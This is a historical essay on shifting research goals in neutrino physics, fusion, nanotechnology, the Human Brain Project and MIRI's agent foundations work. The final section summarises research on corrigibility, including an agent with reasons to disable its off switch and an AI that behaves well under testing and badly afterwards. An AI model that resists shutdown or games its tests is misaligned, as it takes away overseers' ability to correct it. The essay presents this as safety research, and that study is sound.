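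Super-Kamiokande, a 50,000-tonne successor in the same mine, started in April 1996. In *Evidence for oscillation of atmospheric neutrinos*, Fukuda, Hayakawa and colleagues analysed its first 535 days of data and found that the shortage depended on direction. Neutrinos from overhead had travelled about 15 kilometres, while those from below had travelled up to 13,000 kilometres, mostly through the Earth. The missing neutrinos were muon neutrinos that had travelled furthest.

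This is what should happen if neutrinos change type, or *oscillate*, as they travel. For two types, the probability that a neutrino has changed is

P = sin²(2θ) × sin²(1.27 Δm² L/E),

where θ measures how strongly the types mix, Δm² is the difference between their squared masses in square electronvolts, L is the distance in kilometres and E is the energy in billions of electronvolts. The data fit nearly maximal mixing, with sin²(2θ) close to 1, and a Δm² of about 0.002. At an energy of 1, the probability is well under 1 percent after 15 kilometres. After 13,000 kilometres the second sine has gone through many cycles, so small differences in energy average it out to about one half. If all neutrinos had zero mass, Δm² would be zero and none would change.

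*Neutrino. History of a unique particle* (2012) calls this the first model-independent evidence of oscillation. Comparing directions did not require knowing exactly how many neutrinos cosmic rays produce. *Toward the confirmation of atmospheric neutrino oscillations* (2023) reports that electron neutrinos arrived in the expected numbers, so the missing neutrinos had probably become the third type, tau neutrinos. It puts the significance at 6.2 standard deviations, far beyond what physicists attribute to chance.

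### The search that went on

In 1998 the collaboration also published *Search for Proton Decay via p → e+π0* (Shiozawa, Viren and colleagues), which found no such decays and put the lifetime above 1.6 × 10³³ years. Many people signed both papers, including Frederick Reines, Lawrence Sulak and Maurice Goldhaber, who had helped to start IMB. *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0 and p → μ+π0* (2020) raised the limit to 2.4 × 10³⁴ years, using data from 1996 to 2018. The collaboration was still looking for rarer patterns in *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0π0 and p → μ+π0π0* (2026), which covers decays that produce two pions instead of one.

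These limits exclude the simplest SU(5) theory, but they can't rule out proton decay altogether, because more elaborate unified theories have a heavier X boson and predict a longer proton lifetime. The 2020 search used nearly eighteen times as much data as the 1998 search and raised the lifetime limit fifteenfold. Because the predicted lifetime grows with the fourth power of the X boson's mass, this only doubled the minimum mass. Theorists can therefore accommodate the results of a great deal of experimental work with a small adjustment, which is a fair reason to worry that grand unification is a degenerating programme in Lakatos's sense.

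The next detector, Hyper-Kamiokande, will have about eight times Super-Kamiokande's usable volume and should start later this decade. Its best-known task is to compare neutrinos and antineutrinos sent from an accelerator on Japan's east coast. Searching for proton decay is still one of its main goals, and in this channel the detector should eventually be sensitive to lifetimes of around 10³⁵ years. The original goal therefore still affects how large a tank physicists want, although they no longer depend on reaching it.

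### From a power plant to plasma science

Fusion joins light nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. The usual fuel is deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Little of it fuses unless it is extremely hot and stays dense enough for long enough. From the 1970s the American fusion energy programme relied mainly on the *tokamak*, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields hold the hot fuel, a plasma, away from the walls.

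*Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000) traces the programme from its secret beginnings in 1951. For most of that time Congress regarded it as an energy programme, and gave it much more money when energy became a national worry in the 1970s. A 1980 law set 2000 as the target date for a demonstration reactor. The Department of Energy had estimated that this would cost $11.9 billion, with annual spending reaching $700 million. Congress never provided the funds that the law had authorised.

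Anderson's *When Big Science Fails To Deliver, Researchers Invent New Strategies* describes how fusion researchers responded when oil prices fell. In the early 1980s Harold Furth, the head of Princeton's plasma physics laboratory, like others in his field, started to promote his programme as good basic research rather than as the pursuit of a working reactor. Malaria researchers facing budget cuts similarly presented their vaccine work as a contribution to basic immunology, but they had also run into serious scientific obstacles.

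Furth's change was almost the reverse of goal drift, because he gave a new reason for the work while his laboratory carried on with the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR). The reactor's supporters hoped it would release as much fusion energy as it took to heat the plasma.

The US government was slower to change how it described the programme's purpose. In 1984 the House of Representatives told the Department of Energy to establish the science before moving on to engineering, but in 1990 the department set a new target of a demonstration fusion power plant by about 2025. Its plans assumed that budgets would soon rise, and they did not. To stay close to the schedule, the department spent almost everything on the tokamak and cut support for other designs and for general plasma science. Keeping energy as the official goal narrowed the research before anyone knew whether the tokamak would make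 a practical power plant.

Congress ended this arrangement in 1995. It gave the programme $244 million for the next year, about a third less than the year before and 40 percent less than the department had requested, and told it to restructure. An advisory committee met in January 1996, before what the American Institute of Physics called "a somber crowd", to approve a new mission. The institute's bulletin *Krebs Responds to Fusion Energy Advisory Committee Report* (1996) reports that the mission emphasised basic plasma science and alternative designs over the more costly work on power production.

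The Department of Energy's *Strategic Plan for the Restructured U.S. Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (1996) called the old strategy "highly unrealistic" given the money available and dropped the 2025 plant. The new mission was to develop "the knowledge base needed for an economically and environmentally attractive fusion energy source". The programme changed its name from Magnetic Fusion Energy to Fusion Energy Sciences, and in 1998 Congress moved it into the department's science budget.

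The 1996 change was made openly and kept a tie to the founding goal, as refocusing requires, but its justification is harder to classify. Researchers had learned since the 1970s that practical fusion was decades further away than they had hoped, and Rowberg thinks this contributed to the loss of support. But he also suggests that with full funding, a demonstration plant might have been running on the original schedule. I doubt it, since even the best tokamaks of the 1990s produced less fusion power than it took to heat the plasma. The department presented the decision mainly as a response to the budget and did not claim that fusion power had been shown to be impossible or undesirable. Funders later redirected a large neuroscience project for reasons that also went beyond its results.

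### Ignition, and the energy goal again

The best-known advance towards fusion energy came from a weapons laboratory. In *laser fusion*, lasers heat the inside of a small metal can until it fills with X-rays. The X-rays blow off the outside of a fuel capsule, and the recoil crushes the fuel. John Nuckolls began this research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California soon after the laser was invented in 1960. Physics Today's *Lawrence Livermore claims a milestone in laser fusion* describes the goal as reproducing, on a laboratory scale, what happens in the second stage of a thermonuclear weapon.

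Kim Budil, Livermore's director, recalled at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026) that Nuckolls had expected to need about 1,000 joules of laser energy, but the laboratory eventually needed two million. When its National Ignition Facility opened in 2009, staff were confident of success within two years. The campaign ended without success in 2012, and the facility cut back its fusion shots to make room for other weapons research.

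On 5 December 2022, a shot at the National Ignition Facility released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, according to heise online's *National Ignition Facility reports new energy record in nuclear fusion*. In *Achieving target gain 1.5 in fusion experiments at the NIF* (2023), the designer Andrea Kritcher took this as evidence that no fundamental limit prevents a laboratory experiment from producing more energy than the lasers deliver to the target. The result was still far from a power plant, because the lasers drew roughly 300 megajoules of electricity and a plant would have to fire several times a second.

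Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) reports that fusion yields kept rising, reaching 5.2 megajoules in February 2024 and a record 8.6 megajoules in April 2025, the latter a little over four times the laser energy. Upgrading the lasers could make yields above 30 megajoules possible. In October 2025 the laboratory used a fusion shot to expose plutonium from warhead cores to intense neutron radiation. The facility's purpose had not changed, although many people now saw its results as progress towards generating electricity.

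The energy programme, meanwhile, has gone back to setting dates. These are some of the targets and estimates that American officials and lawmakers have given for fusion power:

| Year | Target or estimate |
|---|---|
| 1974 | Demonstration reactor no earlier than the late 1990s |
| 1976 | Demonstration reactor no earlier than 2005 to 2010 |
| 1980 | Demonstration reactor in 2000 |
| 1984 | Practical fusion power 40 to 50 years away |
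| 1990 | Demonstration plant by about 2025 |
| 2025 | Commercial power on the grid by the mid-2030s |

The last target comes from the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Fusion Science and Technology Roadmap* (2025). Under the old strategy, a demonstration plant would have been running by that year. The 1984 estimate, which alarmed Congress, is the only earlier one that could still be right.

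The Department of Energy's *Fusion Science and Technology Roadmap* (2026) gives the programme two aims: to lay the scientific and technological foundations for a fusion energy source and to develop a competitive American fusion industry. It puts private investment at more than $10 billion and lists remaining problems, including how to make materials that can survive in a reactor and how to breed and handle fuel. An Office of Fusion, created in November 2025, coordinates the effort, and the older science programme continues alongside it.

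The energy goal had begun to return before the 2022 shot, since the roadmap follows priorities from a 2020 advisory report with "to deliver fusion energy" in its title. Private money probably did more than the shot to revive the goal. The 1996 plan called for energy development to resume once the path looked affordable and the product attractive enough to justify the cost. The department now expects companies to build the plants, and the roadmap commits it to no particular level of funding. The new date was therefore easier to announce than the one in 1990, but meeting it depends on investors as well as on Congress.

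### What each change kept

At Kamioka, the same tank records both neutrinos and proton decays, if there are any, so one set of data serves both searches. Physicists who had come to look for proton decay already had the skills to study neutrinos, which were the background in that search. Adding the new goal took very little away from the original one, and it would have made sense even if their budget had doubled.

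The smaller fusion budget could not support all three large American tokamaks, so the 1996 plan closed TFTR first, although the department considered all three to be more scientifically productive than ever before. The other two, in San Diego and at MIT, continued as science experiments. The plan was also meant to keep enough people and equipment together to restart energy development later. The change of goal did some good by widening the research to include designs that the old schedule had excluded.

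The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor, which closed in 1997, is the only American tokamak to have run on deuterium and tritium, the mixture that most proposed fusion power plants would use.

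## Nanotechnology and the Human Brain Project: goals changed by coalitions and funders

Nanotechnology's goal changed while money was plentiful, unlike that of American fusion research, which changed when money was short. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler popularised the word "nanotechnology" as the name of a plan to build things molecule by molecule with tiny machines. Some twenty years later the American government was spending about a billion dollars a year on nanotechnology, but hardly any of it went to that plan.

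The Human Brain Project's goal changed faster than nanotechnology's. In 2013 the European Commission backed a plan to simulate a human brain on a supercomputer. Hundreds of neuroscientists protested the next year, and by 2016 the project was mainly building shared tools for other researchers.

### How an assembler was meant to work

Drexler's model was the ribosome, which makes proteins in living cells by joining small molecules in an order set by genes. Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* describes his idea as starting with biology and making it more machinelike. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he proposed *assemblers*, programmable devices of molecular size that would hold reactive molecules in exact positions so that they bonded where the design required. Open Philanthropy quotes his claim that assemblers could "build almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist".

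An assembler could also build another assembler. Drexler imagined one that copies itself in 1,000 seconds. If every copy did the same, the number would double 36 times in ten hours, to about 69 billion. Only the first assembler would therefore be difficult to build. Drexler also warned that copying might run out of control and turn the Earth into "gray goo".

Drexler later replaced the small mobile devices with a design for a factory that would fit on a desk. Conveyors would carry molecular parts to fixed positioning devices, and larger devices would join the results into bigger pieces. He called the basic operation *mechanosynthesis*. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) shows one proposed step, which adds carbon to a workpiece. The tool carries a very reactive carbon group to a strained double bond, where the group inserts itself. The tool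 then twists 90 degrees to break one of the two bonds still holding it to the carbon, and pulls away to break the other.

Drexler expected enormous output because a moving part a million times smaller can repeat its motion about a million times as often, which raises a factory's production per kilogram of machinery by the same factor.

### How recruiting supporters changed the goal

*How Does a Grand Challenge Become Displaced?* (Grodal and O'Mahony, 2017) examines why fields that rally around an ambitious goal so often fall short of it. It uses several research methods to follow the goal of molecular manufacturing through five communities from 1986 to 2005. In a passage quoted in *Field mobilization and how little we know… #PhD* (Hudson, 2018), Grodal and O'Mahony complain that other scholars had concentrated on how a field gathers support and neglected the later stages, when participants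 have to act. A companion study, *Field Expansion and Contraction* (Grodal, 2018), lists five communities in nanotechnology: futurists, government officials, service providers, entrepreneurs and scientists.

Grodal and O'Mahony found that the strategies that won varied support for molecular manufacturing also helped to replace it with less ambitious goals. They call this a "duality of mobilization" and its outcome "goal displacement." This differs from the goal displacement Merton described, in which officials became attached to their own rules, because most people who joined nanotechnology had never been attached to Drexler's goal.

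Granqvist and Laurila (2011), in *Rage against Self-replicating Machines*, trace the same two decades in detail. To record how each group defined nanotechnology, they interviewed 16 participants and analysed 52 issues of a futurist newsletter, 262 items from the journal *Science*, 12 congressional hearings and 327 newspaper stories.

Drexler and his wife, Christine Peterson, founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to promote molecular manufacturing and prepare people for its dangers. They soon adapted their message to new audiences. At the World Economic Forum in 1990 they presented the technology as a clean replacement for polluting factories, and in 1992 Drexler told a congressional hearing chaired by Al Gore that it could solve pollution problems. Foresight also invited prominent chemists to speak at its conferences, which gave the futurists some scientific respectability.

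Scientists, meanwhile, used "nanotechnology" in a broader sense that committed them to much less than the futurists' sense did. In October 1987 Britain's National Physical Laboratory offered money for nanotechnology projects, which it defined as manufacture and measurement between 0.1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Chemists and physicists who already worked at that scale could join the field without changing their research. The futurists objected to this "broader, British meaning" as early as 1990.

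The number of scientific papers with "nano" in the title rose from 378 in 1990 to 1,677 in 1991, according to Bennett and Sarewitz (2005). They attribute the overall growth in such papers partly to scientists relabelling existing work to attract funding and partly to new techniques that made more research possible. A fourfold increase in one year looks too fast for new research alone, so relabelling, or perhaps a change in how the index recorded papers, probably explains much of it.

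The scientists then needed support from Congress. Funding for biomedical research was growing quickly in the late 1990s, while funding for physics, chemistry and engineering had stagnated. A lobbyist told Granqvist and Laurila that a nanotechnology initiative was one way to get the public and elected officials excited about those subjects. Advocates drew freely on the futurists' promises. When President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) in January 2000, he quoted the physicist Richard Feynman's question about what would happen if we could arrange atoms one by one. However, the programme's official definition covers work at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres and doesn't require anyone to build an assembler. One physicist told Granqvist and Laurila that it was nice to have something so broad that failure was not an option.

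Once the scientists had their programme, the futurists became a liability. Europeans had recently turned against genetically modified food, and scientists feared that talk of self-replicating machines would turn the public against nanotechnology too. So they began to publicly reject the vision that had helped win the funding.

Drexler's supporters believed that politicians had been misled. The New Atlantis (2004) argued that lawmakers who discussed the industry's potential were thinking of molecular manufacturing and believed they were funding it. This was probably true of some, but the lobbyist's account suggests that others wanted to support the physical sciences and that the funding did so.

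The futurists were also partly responsible. Grodal found that they and the government officials had first widened the field's boundaries to attract money and attention, and tried to narrow them only after others had started to claim a share. "We'll probably have to keep migrating," wrote Peterson, who by 1998 was resigned to finding new names for the original goal as people looking for funding took over the old ones.

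### Fat fingers, sticky fingers and enzymes

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, was the best-known scientist to turn against assemblers. He had won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for helping to discover fullerenes, which are hollow carbon molecules, and was a leading advocate of the NNI. He had come to nanotechnology after reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 and had spoken at Foresight's conferences.

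In *Scientific American* in September 2001, Smalley made two objections to assemblers. A chemical reaction involves several atoms at once, all within about a nanometre, and he assumed that an assembler would need a separate finger to control each of them. The fingers, themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit into that space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom might bond to a finger and not come off.

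Drexler answered in a 2003 open letter that he had never proposed such fingers. An assembler would position whole reactive molecules, whose bonds already hold their atoms in place. Enzymes and ribosomes already guide reactions without fingers.

Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he thought this created a worse problem. Enzymes work in water, so they cannot make anything that is unstable in water. Living things do not make steel or silicon crystals. Smalley asked Drexler what would replace water in bringing molecules together and holding them in shape if he wanted enzyme-like chemistry without it.

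Drexler replied that machinery would do much of it. Conveyors, rather than random motion, would bring molecules together, and chemical groups built into the tool could imitate the effects of a solvent. Exact positioning would also prevent most unwanted reactions, because molecules that could react wrongly would never meet. He calculated that suitable reactions could run about a million times a second, as reliably as a computer's switches. Smalley agreed that a robot arm could push two molecules together and get a reaction, but thought it would usually be the wrong one. He expected the reactions that worked reliably to make up "a very, very short list".

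Smalley's argument about fingers was weak because it addressed a design that Drexler did not defend. His point about the list was much better. Drexler had calculations for individual steps, but a factory needs enough dependable reactions to make all its own parts, and neither man had experiments that could show how many such reactions exist. Drexler wrote that engineers would first have to build several generations of cruder machines. This left the main disagreement unresolved, and the exchange ended with Smalley accusing Drexler and those around him of having "scared our children".

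### Molecular manufacturing after 2003

Two days after the exchange appeared, President George W. Bush signed a law that made the NNI permanent. The law ordered a feasibility study of molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves, rather than of Drexler's proposals, in which machines would position them. The National Research Council, which advises the American government, did consider Drexler's proposals in its 2006 report *A Matter of Size*. The committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions such systems could carry out, how fast they would run or how many errors they would make, and it recommended experiments to find out. This assessment was fairer than either side's, but it came six years after the government had chosen what to fund.

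Foresight changed as well. In 2005 its leaders gave it a new mission, "To ensure the beneficial implementation of nanotechnology", and played down self-replicating machines. They told members, "We are staying true to the original goals of Foresight." *The nanotechnology we were promised*, a later complaint on the Foresight Institute's website, praises the science that the NNI paid for but denies that it was nanotechnology. It argues that one thousandth of the NNI's budget, or about a million dollars a year, would have been enough for a thorough feasibility study of molecular manufacturing.

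Around 2007 an advocacy group, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, recruited more than 50 people to write future scenarios. Nanowerk reports that their one guideline was to expect nanofactories by 2022 at the latest. Contrary Research's *The Prospects of Molecular Manufacturing* quotes Drexler as saying in 2022 that people were still "in the process of building tools that will enable us to build tools".

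Some of those tools have advanced a great deal. Fraser Stoddart, a keynote speaker at Foresight's 1995 conference, shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for molecular machines, though chemists make them by ordinary synthesis and not with assemblers. Drexler's first paper on the subject, in 1981, proposed designing new proteins as a route to molecular machinery, and David Baker shared the 2024 prize for computational protein design. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, finds that a few small non-profits work explicitly on Drexler's goal and that universities pay it little attention, while related fields such as building structures from DNA are active. Advances in separate tools don't amount to progress on the overall goal, and Drexler had warned in 2003 that uncoordinated science projects would not add up to a factory.

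### The promise to simulate a brain

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, had been simulating pieces of rat brain since 2005 in his Blue Brain Project. In a 2009 talk in Oxford he said he could build a human brain in a computer within ten years. On 28 January 2013 the European Commission chose his Human Brain Project as one of two scientific "flagships", each eligible for up to €1 billion over a decade. Markram and his partners put the full cost at €1.19 billion.

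Markram wanted to build the brain from the bottom up. His group divided each simulated nerve cell into short segments and calculated the voltage V across the membrane of each one with an equation of the form

C dV/dt = −Σ gᵢ(V − Eᵢ) + I.

C is how much charge the membrane stores, gᵢ is how easily one kind of ion passes through it, and Eᵢ is the voltage at which that flow stops. I is the current arriving from neighbouring segments and from other cells. The computer solves these equations for every segment in time steps of a fraction of a millisecond. Researchers can measure only a few of the values directly, so Markram's group estimated the rest, including most of the connections between cells, by applying statistical rules to samples.

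In 2015 the group published a simulation of about 31,000 nerve cells in roughly a third of a cubic millimetre of rat brain. A human brain has about 86 billion, nearly three million times as many.

The lack of data about the brain was a bigger problem than the size of the simulation. A bigger computer would not show how real cells connect, and a model with many estimated values may reproduce realistic activity for the wrong reasons. Markram answered that a simulation would bring scattered results together and reveal which measurements were missing. That is a good reason to simulate a small piece of rat brain, where experimenters can then make those measurements, but they mostly can't make them in a living human brain.

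### The revolt of 2014

The revolt started in the spring of 2014, when the Human Brain Project's leaders left a group of laboratories studying thought and behaviour, led by Stanislas Dehaene in Paris, out of the core funding plan for the next phase. On 7 July more than 150 scientists sent the European Commission an open letter, and several hundred more soon signed it. They argued that the project was too narrow and in serious danger of failing. They asked for an independent review and promised to boycott the project's associated grants if the Commission refused. Peter Dayan, a theoretical neuroscientist in London, called the aim of a large-scale simulation "radically premature".

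The leaders defended the project as mainly a computing effort to which other neuroscientists could attach their own research. Critics thought this confirmed the problem. Yves Frégnac and Gilles Laurent wrote in *Nature* that September that the public expected to learn how the brain works, but the project was turning into costly database management and a search for new kinds of computer. If they were right, the project's working goal had moved away from its founding goal before the Commission changed anything.

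A mediation committee led by Wolfgang Marquardt, the head of the Jülich research centre in Germany, reported in March 2015 and sided with the critics on most points. The mediators wanted research on cognition restored. They also wanted the management replaced, partly because some of the people who allocated money also received it. They thought the project had damaged its credibility by raising unrealistic expectations, and recommended concentrating on computing tools that neuroscientists would use. By then, the project's directors had voted to dissolve the three-member executive committee that Markram led.

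The Human Brain Project opened six sets of online tools in 2016 and later combined them into a shared infrastructure called EBRAINS. Katrin Amunts, a brain anatomist at Jülich, became scientific director. Markram continued Blue Brain with Swiss funding until it closed at the end of 2024, still far from simulating a human brain.

### What the money bought

The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023. It had cost €607 million, about half the original estimate, and the European Union paid €406 million of that. Its members had published more than 3,000 papers and produced a three-dimensional atlas of more than 200 brain regions, which Amunts's group drew from thin slices of 23 donated brains. Because regions differ from person to person, the atlas gives the probability that a particular point belongs to each region.

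Brain simulation continued in a more modest form. Viktor Jirsa's group in Marseille uses scans to build a model of an epilepsy patient's brain, with a few equations for each region instead of a simulation of individual cells. The group uses the model to simulate how seizures spread, which helps surgeons decide which tissue to remove. French hospitals began a clinical trial of the method in 2019, so its value can be judged without relying on how realistic the model looks.

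In August 2023, Miryam Naddaf reported in *Nature* that scientists praised the Human Brain Project's atlas and medical work, and credited it with getting laboratories across Europe to cooperate. But some found the results fragmented, and Frégnac thought the project had produced pieces of a brain and no account of the whole. His criticism is fair by the standard of the 2013 promise, but the Commission had stopped asking for that in 2015, and the project did reasonably well as an infrastructure project.

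### Dilution by allies, revision by a funder

Nobody can date the change in nanotechnology's goal. The British definition of 1987 mattered little at the time, and the scientists who adopted it did not need to change their own research. The case is close to goal drift, because advocates kept using Drexler's promises to justify work that did not help fulfill those promises. Yet many of the steps were deliberate, and the size-based definition was public. Nobody decided before the funding began whether molecular manufacturing deserved a serious trial.

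Readers can trace the change in the Human Brain Project's goals through a dated protest, a published report and the differences between the old and new plans. The protesters had leverage because the European Commission could hardly run a brain project that neuroscientists boycotted. The Foresight Institute had no such leverage over the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which could manage without futurists.

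The decision was clear but not necessarily well founded. Neuroscientists had told Markram before 2013 that too little was known for a whole-brain simulation, so the Commission learned little from the project that it could not have heard earlier. Taking the scientific objections seriously in 2012 would have cost much less. The dispute was also about money, and many who signed the letter worked in fields that stood to gain from a broader project. The change still counts as refocusing, because the mediators gave scientific reasons and the project openly lowered its promise.

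Like the size-based definition of nanotechnology, shared infrastructure offers something to almost every laboratory, and it is hard to say what would count as failure. One measure is whether researchers want it enough to keep it going. The Commission gave EBRAINS another €38 million for 2024 to 2026, so its managers will soon have to show that researchers do.

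## Agent foundations, 2013 to 2026

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, set the goal of agent foundations and employed the core researchers. No coalition or outside funder changed that goal. MIRI let the researchers go in 2024 because its leaders thought advanced AI would arrive before the research could matter. Most of the field continued without MIRI.

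MIRI had changed direction before. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to making such an AI safe. It spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building communities of people who took AI safety seriously, then adopted its present name and concentrated on research from 2013.

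Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein set out the founding goal of agent foundations in a 2014 technical agenda for MIRI. They wanted to develop a mathematical account of reasoning, decisions and goals, rather than design a safe AI themselves. The account would have to let whoever did design one know why it should work. Passing tests would not be enough, because a system smarter than its testers might behave well in the tests and badly afterwards.

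Agent foundations researchers first asked what a program should do if computing power were unlimited. Claude Shannon had done this for chess in 1950. A computer without limits could play perfectly by following every line of play to the end. With something like 10^120 possible games, nobody could run that program, but it showed what a practical chess program was approximating. Soares and Fallenstein pointed out that nobody could write the equivalent program for an agent acting in the real world, even assuming unlimited computing power. They took this as a sign that people were still confused about what such an agent is.

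### Trusting a successor

An AI that can improve itself has to decide whether to trust the improved version. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same T. It can't foresee everything a cleverer successor will do, so it has to approve the successor on general grounds:

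1. If the successor takes an action, T contains a proof that the action is safe.
2. If T contains a proof that an action is safe, the action is safe.
3. So whatever the successor does will be safe.

The agent can establish step 1 by reading the successor's code. Step 2 is a problem because, as the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only when T already proves P. This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P", and add the denial of P to T as a new axiom. The enlarged system can then prove that T does not prove P, which amounts to proving its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that. The denial of P therefore contradicts T, so T proves P.

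In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described an obstacle to an agent trusting a successor that uses the same proof system. The agent would have to prove each of the successor's actions safe one by one, which it was meant to avoid. Hilbert had met the same limit on what a system can prove about itself. An agent can still trust a successor that uses a weaker system, but then every generation has to be weaker than its parent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called an agent *tiling* if it approves of successors that reason as it does, since the pattern can then repeat like tiles on a floor.

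Löb's theorem can also be useful. In 2014 a group that included both of them studied programs that play the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's code. In this game each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. One of the programs cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two copies of this program cooperate, even though each copy's choice depends on the other's. If there is a proof that both cooperate, each copy will find it and cooperate. The formal system can prove this conditional statement, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that both cooperate.

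### Choices, off switches and agents inside the world

An agent that can read its own code also has trouble making ordinary choices. If it is offered either $5 or $10, it has to compare what would happen in each case. But if it takes the $5, then "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true in ordinary logic, because "I take the $10" is false. An agent that found a proof of this sentence would take the $5, making the sentence true. Löb's theorem implies that some natural designs do find such a proof. The agent needs an account of what would have happened if it had acted otherwise, and ordinary logic doesn't supply one.

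Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in 2017 that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. This rule gives sensible results for two identical programs in a prisoner's dilemma. But applying it requires knowing what would follow if the procedure gave a different output, and there is still no account of how to determine that.

MIRI called an agent *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In 2015 Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong analysed an agent with an off switch. If the agent expects 10 units of value from carrying on and none from shutting down, it has a reason to disable the switch. If its designers add a reward of 12 for shutting down, it has a reason to press the switch itself. The designers can try to make the two outcomes equal in value, but an agent indifferent to the switch has no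 reason to keep it working or to build one into its successor. The four researchers found no design that met all their requirements.

Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, both of MIRI, later treated these problems as parts of a single one. In the usual mathematical models, an agent receives observations from the world and sends back actions, like someone playing a video game. A real agent is part of the world it reasons about and is too small to hold a complete model of it. That world can also contain copies of the agent and people able to alter the agent. Garrabrant and Demski called this condition *embedded agency* in a 2018 series of essays.

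### A market in mathematical claims

The agenda's best-known result concerns uncertainty about facts that an agent could work out given enough time, which every embedded agent has. Someone who doesn't know the 87,653rd digit of π is uncertain in this way, whereas someone who doesn't know how a coin landed has to look at it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues explain in *Logical Induction* (2016) that probability theory doesn't allow for this kind of uncertainty. Its laws require a reasoner to be at least as sure of a claim as of anything that implies it. If the digit is a 7, that follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so an ideal reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

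"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices. Each mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the sentence on day n is the price at which traders can buy shares from it or sell shares to it that day. Meanwhile, a slow *deductive process* produces a growing list of theorems.

A trader is a rule for deciding what to buy and sell each day in the light of the prices. If it buys x shares of a sentence φ on day i (with x negative for a sale), this adds

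x × (v − Pᵢ(φ))

to its net worth. Pᵢ(φ) is the price that day, and v is 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. On any given day many sentences are unsettled, so a trader's net worth has a range of possible values, depending on how those sentences turn out. The trader *exploits* the market if these values, taken over all days, never fall below some fixed loss but have no upper limit.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same work, defines a reasoner as satisfying the *logical induction criterion* if no efficiently computable trader exploits its prices. A trader is efficiently computable if the time needed to work out its trades for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Without that restriction, a trader could calculate the answers before the reasoner did, and no computable reasoner could avoid being exploited. The criterion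 relaxes the standard used in an old argument for ordinary probability, which is that someone whose odds break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets certain to lose.

The criterion is easiest to understand through the trades it has to prevent. Suppose that for every input n, the reasoner prices both "this program outputs 0" and "this program outputs 1" at 70 cents. A trader can sell one share of each, collect $1.40 and owe at most $1, because the two sentences can't both be true. The trader makes at least 40 cents on every input without running the program. To satisfy the criterion, the reasoner must therefore eventually set prices that add up to about $1 or less.

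A similar argument applies to statistical patterns. Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 5 cents, and the digits behave as if they were random. A trader can buy 1,000 of these shares for $50 and expect them to pay out about $100. If it bets only part of its money and waits for old bets to settle before making new ones, it can limit its losses while its profits keep growing. So the price has to approach 10 cents.

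Garrabrant and colleagues also showed that a computer could find prices that satisfy the criterion. They combined all the efficient traders into one imaginary firm, giving each a budget and a shrinking share of the capital, so that if any single trader could exploit the market, the firm could too. Each day the algorithm searches for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing, however the open questions turn out. With a single sentence, if the firm would buy at 30 cents and sell at 40, it does neither at some price in between. If it would still buy at $1, the price can be $1, since no share is ever worth more. The search requires the firm's demand to change smoothly with the price, so traders may not switch suddenly from buying to selling. With many sentences, a standard fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist.

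### What the result solved and what it left open

Researchers had been listing properties that a good reasoner about logic should have since at least 1950, when the statistician I. J. Good wrote about the problem. Garrabrant and colleagues derived most of the properties on their own list from a single criterion, and they called a reasoner that meets it a logical inductor. If a simple program can generate a series of theorems, a logical inductor learns to give them high probability, often long before anyone could prove them. Its beliefs also become consistent in the limit.

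A logical inductor can also price sentences about its own prices. One example is "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". Any price below 50 cents makes the sentence true and therefore underpriced, and any other price makes it false and overpriced. The inductor's price settles extremely close to 50 cents, where no trader whose demand changes smoothly with the price can reliably tell which side of 50 cents it is on.

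Logical inductors learn to trust their future beliefs more than their present ones, which is the result most relevant to the agenda. They also come to consider it very likely that arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction below a given length, for greater and greater lengths. This doesn't violate Gödel's theorem, because assigning a statement a high probability doesn't prove it. The result eases the obstacle that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had found, since a reasoner can have a well-founded degree of confidence in a later version of itself even where it could never have a proof.

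But the guarantees apply only in the long run. The reasoner would still satisfy the criterion if the first billion days of prices were nonsense, because no trader can make an infinite profit in a billion days. The algorithm, like Shannon's perfect chess player, is also far too slow to use. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

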